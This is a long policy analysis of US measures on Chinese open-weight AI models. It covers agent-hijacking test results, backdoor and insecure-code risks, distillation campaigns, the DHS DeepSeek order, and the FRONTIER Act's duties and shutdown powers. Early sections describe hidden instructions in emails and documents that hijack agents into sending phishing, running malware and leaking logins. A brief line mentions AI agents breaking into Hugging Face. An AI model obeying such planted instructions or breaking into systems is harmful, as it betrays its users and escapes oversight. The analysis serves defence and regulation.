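Agent hijacking was among the most serious problems. An agent is a model that can use tools such as email, and an attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in something the agent reads. CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those based on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

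A newer model from a different Chinese company did much better. In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, hiding them in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. CAISI then used software to devise new attacks against each model it compared. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

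Nationality is therefore a poor guide to how well a model resists hijacking. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 resisted it better than the other open models that CAISI tested. Shortly after that result, in August, Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argued that no Chinese model would come close to passing a standard covering hijacking, jailbreaks, backdoors and political alignment. That may still be true of the standard as a whole.

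The risk of insecure code is harder to assess. Just Security cites a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 is up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentions subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. If the usual rate were 20%, it could rise to 30%. Most business software never mentions those subjects, but a charity for Tibetan exiles might mention them constantly. The finding doesn't show that DeepSeek intended this. Political training could have damaged the model's coding as a side effect, which would be just as risky for the charity.

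Political bias is easier to measure, and it varies with the language. In its 2025 tests, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. CAISI (2025) later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on political subjects in four languages. Its answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. This bias matters much more for a school or a news service than for DoorDash's code review.

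The most alarming possibility is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Nobody has publicly shown one in a leading Chinese model. Yeni Şafak reports that the House chairmen's investigation did not establish that Chinese models had caused a cyberattack or data leak at Airbnb, Anysphere or DoorDash. The chairmen correctly warn that ordinary tests may miss such problems, but Uren replies that this is probably true of any AI system.

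A company can reduce the risk without identifying a backdoor. DoorDash accepts only secure file formats, which should prevent a downloaded file from running code when someone opens it. It also checks each file's cryptographic hash, which shows whether anyone altered the file after Moonshot published it, but not whether Moonshot's own file is harmless. Limiting what the model can do is more useful, because a compromised agent can then suggest a change to the code but can't install it.

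American hosts may not do this checking for their customers. According to Just Security, Microsoft is the only major provider to have publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now warns in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves safety evaluation to the customer.

### Dependence on a foreign supplier

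The House Committee on Homeland Security compares Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later created a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to trace, because anyone can adapt and rename them, and say replacing them can take months of work.

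They also cite evidence that China wants to use technology to gain influence abroad. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a Chinese state academy described a strategy of combining cheap technology exports with products that are hard to switch away from.

The comparison works for the difficulty of switching but not for control, because Moonshot can't disable a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A supplier can still stop publishing new models or charge more for them, as Moonshot has begun to do with large hosts. A company with an old copy would keep a working product that slowly fell behind its competitors'. That is a commercial risk for Airbnb, and it would be a larger risk for the country if thousands of companies faced it at the same time.

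Buyers can limit this dependence themselves by making it easy to switch their products to another model. The previous section covered the other remedy, a better supply of American open models, which requires government action.

### The copying of American models

In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA (the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity) published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of this. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

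The agencies describe how the companies did it:

- They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.
- They sent requests through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that hide where a request comes from.
- They spread the work across several cloud providers and switched automatically when one blocked them.

The advisory is the US government's most detailed public account, but parts of it are questionable. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The stated dates look wrong, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, though DeepSeek could have used them for later versions. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, but OpenAI released that model under a permissive licence, so it is hard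 to call training on its answers theft.

They also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. Distilled data can't be the core by volume, because developers train large models on trillions of tokens and the advisory counts only billions. It could still matter a lot in the later stages of training, when developers train a model to reason and write code.

China disputes the accusation, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). Steptoe also reports that China's commerce ministry rejected a separate American accusation about the theft of Google's AI trade secrets, saying that Chinese AI companies had progressed through sustained investment in research. Of the companies accused of distillation, Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about its reported use of the technique, and DeepSeek could not be reached for an earlier story about its place on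 a US blacklist. The strongest evidence against these companies may be what happened when American companies improved their defences.

That evidence comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story that relies on unnamed sources. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the release was delayed. One source said this was partly because of better safeguards against distillation, which suggests that Z.ai wasn't relying only on its own research.

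Distillation wrongs American developers, but it doesn't make a model more dangerous to a hospital that runs it. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) makes a similar point about the government's case against Moonshot, which concerned fraudulent access and smuggled chips. The same complaint would apply to a closed Chinese model trained the same way.

### What each measure can reach

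Once a model's weights are on thousands of servers, any restriction has to target someone the government can find, such as a contractor, a cloud company or the Chinese developer.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS order on DeepSeek | In force | Civilian agencies and products they buy | Other Chinese models and private use |
| Ban on Chinese models in federal contract work | Proposed | Federal contractors | Companies with no federal business |
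| AI bill of materials | Proposed | Products whose makers know and report what is inside | Renamed models of unknown origin |
| Entity List | Z.ai is listed; officials had held back DeepSeek's listing as of June | American exports to the company | Downloads from the company |
| Supply-chain rule on hosting | Considered | American cloud companies | Copies on private machines |
| Sanctions for distillation | Threatened, and proposed in a bill | Contracts and payments involving the developer | Free copies already downloaded |
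| Rule on overseas computing | In force since 19 November | Training of future models | Models already published |

### The DeepSeek order

DHS issued the order on 24 July 2026 under a 2018 law on threats to the government's technology supply chain, and published it on 20 October. Civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies can ask for exceptions, for example to protect mission-critical functions, and that the secretary will review the order every year. The order doesn't cover national security systems, which come under separate rules.

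The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. Based on the order's published description, agencies would need an exception to buy a product from an American startup that fine-tuned DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran it in Virginia, even though no data would go to China.

DHS's other reason was that the models themselves might contain malware or security flaws. The order, quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*, supported this with research on DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate software from the weights. CAISI's hijacking tests would have been better evidence. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* adds that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to American models.

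The order is still a reasonable precaution for agencies, which have other models to choose from. But it names only DeepSeek, so an agency could comply by replacing a DeepSeek product with one built on Kimi or Qwen and still face most of the same risks.

The order's effect on private companies depends on how widely it applies. The law firm Steptoe reads it as requiring federal vendors to keep DeepSeek out of their own operations, and expects this to discourage them from using DeepSeek's models for any purpose. Other accounts of the order mention only what agencies run and buy. A company with both federal and private customers will probably follow the stricter reading, because losing a federal contract would cost more than changing models.

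China's foreign ministry said it opposed stretching the idea of national security and politicising technology. Its commerce ministry complained that the order disregarded efforts by Presidents Trump and Xi to improve trade relations.

### Federal contracts, critical infrastructure and a bill of materials

The House chairmen want to extend the restrictions beyond DeepSeek, though none of their recommendations is law. According to Yeni Şafak, the chairmen's November report makes 12 recommendations, including banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them.

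Members of both parties have proposed limits on the federal government's use of Chinese AI. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would bar agencies from using AI from companies tied to foreign adversaries without prior approval, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies*. The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), from October 2026, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports.

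The hard part for Congress is defining contract work. A narrow rule would cover only the software a contractor delivers, while a broad one would also cover the tools its programmers use. Under the broad rule, a defence company might have to stop its programmers from using a coding assistant built on Kimi. That has some justification, since flawed code from an assistant can end up in the delivered product. But a contractor should be checking its code anyway, whoever wrote it, and the narrow rule would be much easier to follow.

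In critical infrastructure, the risk similarly depends on what the agent does. A hijacked agent is much more likely to hurt people if it controls pumps at a water plant than if it answers billing questions, so the chairmen's focus on sensitive functions is sensible. In July, before publishing their report, they told DoorDash they wanted "appropriately tailored safeguards" in high-risk uses, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

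For the water plant, however, requiring models to pass a security test would protect people better than banning them by country of origin. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues for mandatory safety testing of models from every country. A rule that any agent with access to the pumps must resist hijacking would exclude DeepSeek's R1-0528 and any American model that failed the test. Tests can't rule out a backdoor, so banning Chinese models from the few most dangerous functions could still make sense as an extra precaution.

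An AI bill of materials, which lists the models and components inside a product, would make all of these rules easier to enforce. Anysphere, for example, disclosed only after releasing Composer 2 that it had started from Kimi K2.5. With such a list, a bank that had decided against Chinese models could have known this before letting its programmers use Composer 2.

The list depends on what suppliers know and admit. A developer might download a model that someone else had renamed and honestly report the wrong origin. Just Security also argues that labelling Chinese models would be meaningless without public test results. Naming the base model and linking to its results would answer that objection and would cost little if a public body ran the tests. Just Security estimates that CAISI could run them regularly for $60 million a year. That is less than the $100 million in the June draft bill.

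### Blacklists and sanctions

The Commerce Department's Entity List mainly restricts exports. According to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek* (2026), American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a listed company, and the government will probably refuse it. Z.ai is on the list, yet anyone can download its GLM-5.3 model. An interagency committee approved DeepSeek's listing in 2025, but as of June 2026 the administration had delayed it and the listings of more than 100 other companies to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. Listing DeepSeek could make it harder for the company to obtain American chips, but would probably do little to reduce use of its models' weights in the United States.

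Commerce has a more direct tool in its programme on foreign technology in American supply chains. Just Security argues that the department could use it to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese services. There are two precedents. In June 2024, the department banned antivirus software from one company, Kaspersky, because Russian law could force the company to help Russian intelligence. In January 2025, the department banned a whole category of Chinese technology for connected cars.

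A hosting ban would affect many users, because the largest models need several machines and many users rely on hosting companies to run them. It would affect small models less, because a company can run them privately on one chip. Axios reports that the administration considered a milder version in 2025, which would have allowed American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. No host could honestly guarantee that a model has no hidden flaws, so that rule might have had the same effect as a ban.

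The White House first responded to distillation by offering to cooperate with American developers. In a memo on 23 April 2026, it promised to promote information sharing among them, help them detect extraction and look for ways to punish offenders, according to Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that the United States might sanction Chinese open-weight developers. Representative Huizenga's bill would have the government consider using both the Entity List and emergency economic powers under a 1977 law, The Straits Times reports.

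Sanctions would be awkward to apply to weights that are free to download. If the government froze dealings with Moonshot, a large American host could no longer sign the agreement that Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence requires, and would probably drop the model. A small company that doesn't need an agreement pays Moonshot nothing, so there would be no payment to block. It might still stop using the model, because lawyers would have to decide whether accepting Moonshot's licence counted as dealing with Moonshot.

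Proving that distillers stole trade secrets is also difficult. In October, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, under a law against trade-secret theft. A jury had already convicted Ding of stealing thousands of pages of confidential documents. Distillers, by contrast, pay for answers that a company sells to the public, then use them in a way the company's terms forbid. That is a breach of contract, but it is less clear that the answers are trade secrets.

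### Slowing the next model

American developers can defend themselves against distillation without sanctions. The three agencies recommend that developers detect suspicious accounts, share information, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that companies could also switch these users to a weaker model without telling them.

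These defences could hurt honest customers. Warning signs include an account that runs day and night and a new subscription that immediately reaches its limit. An American startup with an agent working overnight could match both. If the model's developer quietly gave it worse answers, the startup might blame its own software for weeks. Developers should at least let verified companies ask whether they have been flagged.

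The Commerce Department added pressure on 19 November with a rule requiring licences before Chinese companies can use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses that access completely.

The effect on open models could be large. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the best closed models when Moonshot published its weights. If no better open model appeared, the gap would grow to about eight months after six months and 14 months after a year. That would give defenders more time to fix their systems and American open developers more time to catch up, but companies that build on Kimi would have an ageing base model.

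This forecast could easily be wrong. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, four days after the rule took effect. The company built GLM-5.4 on an existing 750-billion-parameter model and says a new design lets the new model match others three or four times as large. Tighter limits on computing also give Chinese developers a stronger reason to make their models more efficient.

### What the First Amendment may bar

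The First Amendment restricts laws that limit speech, and scholars disagree about whether model weights count as speech. If they do and a court applies its strictest test, the government must show a compelling reason for a ban and prove that no narrower rule would work.

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly give instructions to machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An essay in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models have a clear claim to the strongest protection because they are made from human expression and imitate it. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* rejects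 much of that argument but accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

It was still unsettled whether model weights are speech in October 2026, when *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) advised lawmakers to build speech protections into any licensing system either way.

Some measures are much less vulnerable to legal challenge than others. The DeepSeek order and the proposed contract rules face less risk because the government has wide freedom to choose what it buys, though a broad rule on contractors' private work would face more. A security-based hosting rule would be less vulnerable than a ban on downloading or republishing weights because it regulates a commercial service. The ban would be the most vulnerable because American researchers could argue that it stops them from reading, studying and sharing information.

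The government's reason for a restriction matters too. Banning models because they repeat Communist Party talking points would target a viewpoint, which courts usually treat as the worst kind of speech restriction. A rule against models that are easy to hijack avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the political views in their output. Congress should therefore base binding rules on security and address political bias only through published test results.

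Kyle Chan of Brookings raised the constitutional problem in July. He and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security thought procurement rules and published security findings would work better than a ban, according to Outlook India's report on the proposed curbs.

### Would restrictions help American open developers?

Supporters expect restrictions to create customers for American models. Just Security argues that Chinese models are displacing American open-source developers. If federal contractors couldn't use Kimi, some would pay Amazon to host Ergo or hire Reflection to adapt Beam. That income could help fund the next American release.

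Startups make the opposite argument. In July, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies warned that denying them models available abroad would raise their costs while foreign competitors kept full access. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* reports that the group cited a survey in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models in their products. The figure doesn't show how many of those models were Chinese.

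The added cost may be smaller than the startups fear. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a closed American model of similar ability, on seven tests. DeepSeek was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Losing DeepSeek would have been a nuisance for a company that only needs a model's answers.

A ban would be a bigger problem for a company that wants to modify the model, because nobody outside OpenAI can download GPT-5.4 mini. Anysphere, for example, needed weights to build Composer 2. Before Ergo appeared on 1 December, a ban would have left such a company with clearly weaker American base models. It would also have hurt some American open developers, since several of their largest releases started from Chinese weights. A ban would do less harm now that Ergo is available, but one strong model that is a few days old is not a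 secure supply, because Amazon could change its terms or stop publishing.

A general ban would also take away a tool from defenders, such as the Chinese model that Hugging Face used after July's break-in.

If Congress restricted private use of Chinese open models now, many companies would probably move to closed models, which would help OpenAI and Anthropic more than Reflection. If American open models first stayed competitive for a year or two, most companies could switch to them easily, and fewer would need a law to make them. Restricting federal contracts is a reasonable compromise, because it creates demand for American models while still letting startups with no government business use whatever works.

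### China may cut the supply itself

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed licences for exports of its most advanced AI models. ChinaTalk (2026) explains that the draft would cover the weights and core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a recognised measure, such as overall ability, usage or training efficiency.

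No Chinese model is known to have met the first condition by late October. The largest had used about a fifth of the computing power it requires. The limit on size is more important. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the delayed GLM-5.5 would have about 3 trillion. A smaller model such as GLM-5.4 could still meet the ranking condition, which is vague because testing organisations often rank models differently.

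The draft exempts technology that is already public, so American companies could keep the models they have. It might also be lenient toward new open releases, since AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry took comments until 15 November and has required exporters to register in the meantime. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights during that period, so registration hasn't stopped open releases.

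China has reasons to let open releases continue. Open weights have won Chinese companies users and trust around the world, and the state newspaper Global Times presents openness as China's consistent position. But the draft would let officials decide case by case, so they could refuse a licence for a model that was unusually good at hacking, or during a trade dispute. Steptoe warned in October that China might respond to the DeepSeek order with measures of its own.

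A Chinese refusal would affect an American company that builds on Kimi in much the same way as an American ban on new versions. The company could keep its current copy but would get no successor. It can prepare for either decision by testing its product on Ergo or another American model now, while it has time to fix whatever breaks.

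## Which safety duties can a developer of open models meet?

Developers of open models can meet almost any duty that applies before they publish the weights, including testing, a written risk plan and an outside audit. Afterwards, they can report incidents they learn about and switch off their own service, but they can't monitor or shut down copies on other people's machines. California's current law requires only things an open developer can do. The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, is mostly workable, though it is unclear how its emergency powers apply to downloaded copies. Its bigger problem is that it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No Chinese model was known to have crossed that threshold by late October 2026, and most of the Claude models released this year are below it.

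### What California tried and what it kept

The argument over these duties began with SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models, write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to carry out a "full shutdown".

Developers of open models objected that nobody can shut down a model that other people have downloaded. The legislature accepted this, and the final text limited the shutdown requirement to training runs and copies that the developer controlled. A company could have complied by turning off its own servers.

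Developers of open models would have found it harder to meet SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care over copies that other people had fine-tuned. Responsibility would have moved to the fine-tuner only if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. If someone spent $5,000 on removing a model's refusals, the original developer would still have had to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent serious harm from such copies.

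Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it targeted models by cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the disclosure requirements but dropped the shutdown, the yearly audit and the responsibility for modified copies. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar to SB 53 but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

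Illinois legislators passed their own frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related. Utah's HB 286 used the same computing threshold as California's law and would have required safety plans and incident reports, but the White House called it "unfixable" and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

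### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft was 269 pages long, with separate titles on frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would have blocked some state AI laws for three years. The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the block on state laws.

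On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-model part as a separate bill, H.R. 9925 (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours; obey emergency orders |
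| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a risk plan; pay for a yearly compliance audit; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the plan is good enough |

The July text would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. This block has no end date, unlike the one in the June draft. States could still enforce general laws, regulate people who use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

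Shutdown isn't one of the three areas. On a plain reading, Congress would override the state duties that developers of open models can meet, but states could still impose a shutdown duty, which those developers can't meet.

That gap matters more now that Trahan has changed course. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her new summary, released on November 19, would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does, an approach called floor preemption. The full text isn't out yet. A state could then require developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, which no open developer could do. Because developers can't publish weights in only 49 states, that state's law might end open releases of covered models nationwide unless a court blocked it.

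Matt Schruers, who runs the technology trade group CCIA, argues for one national standard. He told a panel on 1 December that inconsistent state rules hurt small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). For most duties, inconsistent rules add costs but still allow compliance, since a developer can write one risk plan that satisfies the strictest state. But a developer could not comply with a state rule requiring it to shut down downloaded copies of its model. Congress therefore has a good reason to set a single national rule on shutdown, even if it sets only minimum standards for other duties and lets states go further.

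The bill is unlikely to become law in its present form. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse in January. Trahan will be in the majority in the next Congress, so her version will probably be the starting point.

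### Testing, risk plans and audits before release

A developer has full control of a model until it publishes the weights, so testing is the easiest duty for an open developer to accept. The FRONTIER Act lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, which can trigger a new public report. A company that had sold access to a model for a month would therefore have to report again before or when it published the weights. This timing is sensible because a model can be safe enough behind a company's filters but not without them. The White House's voluntary framework, by contrast, leaves open models out.

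The bill doesn't specify how to test an open model. Large developers would choose their own danger thresholds, and the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for their plans. Those requirements should include testing a copy of the model retrained to stop refusing harmful requests.

The lowest tier has a gap. A small frontier developer would have to publish the risk assessments it carried out under its risk plan, but only large developers need a plan. A small developer could therefore comply by truthfully reporting that it had assessed no risks.

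An open developer can write a risk plan as easily as a closed one, but it has to judge the model's risk once, before releasing the weights. Under the bill, the licensed organisations treat a model's risk as acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A closed developer can repeat that judgement every few months and add a filter if the answer changes. An open developer's judgement has to hold for as long as people keep using the weights, so its plan should leave a larger margin for the risk that better tools and training methods could add.

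One of the bill's definitions excludes dangerous information only if people could already find it somewhere other than an AI model. A developer therefore couldn't argue that its model adds no marginal risk because Kimi gives the same answers. This would make it harder for developers to use each release to justify the next. But the bill's main definition covers only weapons help that is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from a downloadable model is publicly available. Congress should clarify whether such help counts as publicly available.

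Audits also work well before release, because an open developer can give an auditor everything a closed one can. The yearly audit checks whether a company followed its own plan, and licensed organisations check whether the largest companies' plans are adequate. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes this design because it doesn't write technical standards into law, so the methods can change as models do.

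Duties that arise after release are harder for an open developer to meet. Suppose a licensed organisation approves a model in March, the company publishes the weights in April, and in July a new technique doubles the model's success at hacking. The organisation has seven days to report that its earlier finding no longer holds, and the developer then has seven days to describe its response. A closed developer can change its filters the same day, while an open developer is left with suspending its own service, warning the public, telling software makers which flaws the model exploits and holding back the next version. The organisation must then give an opinion on whether these steps bring the risk back to an acceptable level, and it might conclude that nothing would.

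The organisations need to report only once every six months, so a company could train and publish an open model between two reports. A better rule would require the review before a very large developer publishes the weights of a covered model. This would delay the release by some weeks, but a bad result can change the outcome only before the weights are published.

### Reporting incidents and watching users

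The bill gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, starting when they learn enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. This suits open developers because it doesn't punish them for failing to report incidents they had no way of seeing. It also means they will report fewer incidents than closed developers.

Reports from other people can fill part of the gap. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public send confidential reports to the same office, so a security firm like CrowdStrike could report an attack that the model's developer knew nothing about. The Act would be stronger if it also required reports from large hosting companies, which have the customer records.

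Some of the bill's definitions only make sense for closed models. An incident includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" the weights. Once a developer publishes weights under Apache 2.0, everyone has permission to copy and change them, so nothing is unauthorised. If the licence forbids removing safeguards, every copy on Hugging Face with the safeguards removed might be a reportable incident. A developer with a more careful licence would then have more to report than one with a permissive licence. It is also unclear how "loss of control" applies to open models, because the bill doesn't define the term and developers who publish weights give up control on purpose.

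Monitoring users is the duty open developers are least able to meet. The FRONTIER Act doesn't directly require it, though the licensed organisations would review how the largest companies monitor risks. An open developer can watch only its own service and public download sites, so a duty to monitor should fall on whoever runs the model for customers.

Monitoring private copies of a model would require software that reports back to the developer. Skilled users would remove it, and honest users would lose the privacy that led many of them to choose an open model.

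### Shutdown on order

Two bills that would give the government shutdown powers appeared in the week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The first, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). According to Crowell & Moring, it would require companies to "[m]aintain a technical capability" to shut down their AI systems, and the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

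Whether an open developer can comply with the bill depends on what counts as a company's system. An open developer can comply as easily as any other if the term covers only the servers the company runs. If it also covers downloaded copies, no open developer can comply, and the bill would in effect ban open releases. California lawmakers debated this question in 2024 and settled it with a few words about control, which Congress could reuse.

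The second power is in the FRONTIER Act. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that poses a present or impending risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It would work like this:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. It lasts up to 45 days.
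2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it only with a new finding based on current facts.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could face ten years in prison.

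A process like this is better than what exists now. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that the June order against Anthropic's models relied on improvised powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way a federal agency could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

An order restricting an open model under the FRONTIER Act would reach only some copies. It would apply to modified versions, including fine-tuned and compressed ones, and to later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act "in concert or participation" with them.

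Suppose the secretary orders an American developer to stop deploying an open model that 50 other companies host. The developer has to switch off its service and take down its official download page. A host that shares revenue with the developer probably has to stop too. A host that downloaded the weights under Apache 2.0 and has never spoken to the developer could reasonably say it isn't acting in concert with anyone. So could a hospital with a private copy or a startup that had fine-tuned one, even though the order covers the startup's version of the model.

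Closing the official channels would still help, because most users of the largest models depend on hosting services, but it wouldn't stop a capable attacker who had already saved a copy.

The uncertainty is dangerous mainly for the developer. If a court ruled that the developer was still deploying the model through copies it can't control, a single 90-day order could cost the developer $900 million. The bill should state that a developer complies once it has stopped its own distribution, asked public sites to remove their copies and notified the hosts it knows about. If the government wants independent hosts to stop as well, it should give them their own order and hearing.

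### Liability for a modified copy

Safety laws of this kind don't replace ordinary liability. The FRONTIER Act leaves states' generally applicable laws in force, so someone harmed by a model could still sue under them. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes principles that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published on 30 November. Amodei wants companies to be responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with an AI law, with responsibility divided according to fault.

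A developer of open models can comply with a rule based on fault. Suppose a company publishes a model, a hobbyist removes its refusals and posts the result, and a criminal uses that copy to shut down a hospital. The criminal is most at fault, and the hobbyist may share some of the blame. The company's share should depend on whether it tested a copy without refusals before release, what it found, and whether the model gave criminals anything they couldn't already download.

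Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm caused with its model, regardless of the precautions it had taken. This would give developers a strong reason to be careful and help victims, who are unlikely to recover much from an anonymous hacker. But a developer can't control or even count the people who use its weights, so insurers would struggle to price the risk. A company as large as Amazon might accept that risk, but a university probably wouldn't release its weights at all.

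It is hard to decide how much a copy of a model must change before someone else becomes responsible for it. SB 1047 used money and computing power, which are easy to measure but don't track danger very well. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars of computing, yet it may increase the danger more than a $10 million project to improve a model's French. Foreseeability seems a better guide. Developers know that people will remove a model's refusals, so they should plan for that. But if a stranger spends months teaching a model to hack, using data the developer never had, most of the blame should move to the stranger.

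Crowell & Moring lists two other proposals that would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking by those agents: the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act. For open models, the bills need to define who the developer is. In the South Korean case, one person wrote the ARTEX agent software, DeepSeek trained the main model, a reseller probably passed on the requests, and someone else carried out the attack.

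The FRONTIER Act has a related problem for people who only adapt models, because it counts the computing power of "the original training run" together with that of any later fine-tuning. A university that lightly fine-tuned a covered open model for a minority language might therefore become a frontier developer and have to publish reports and obey emergency orders.

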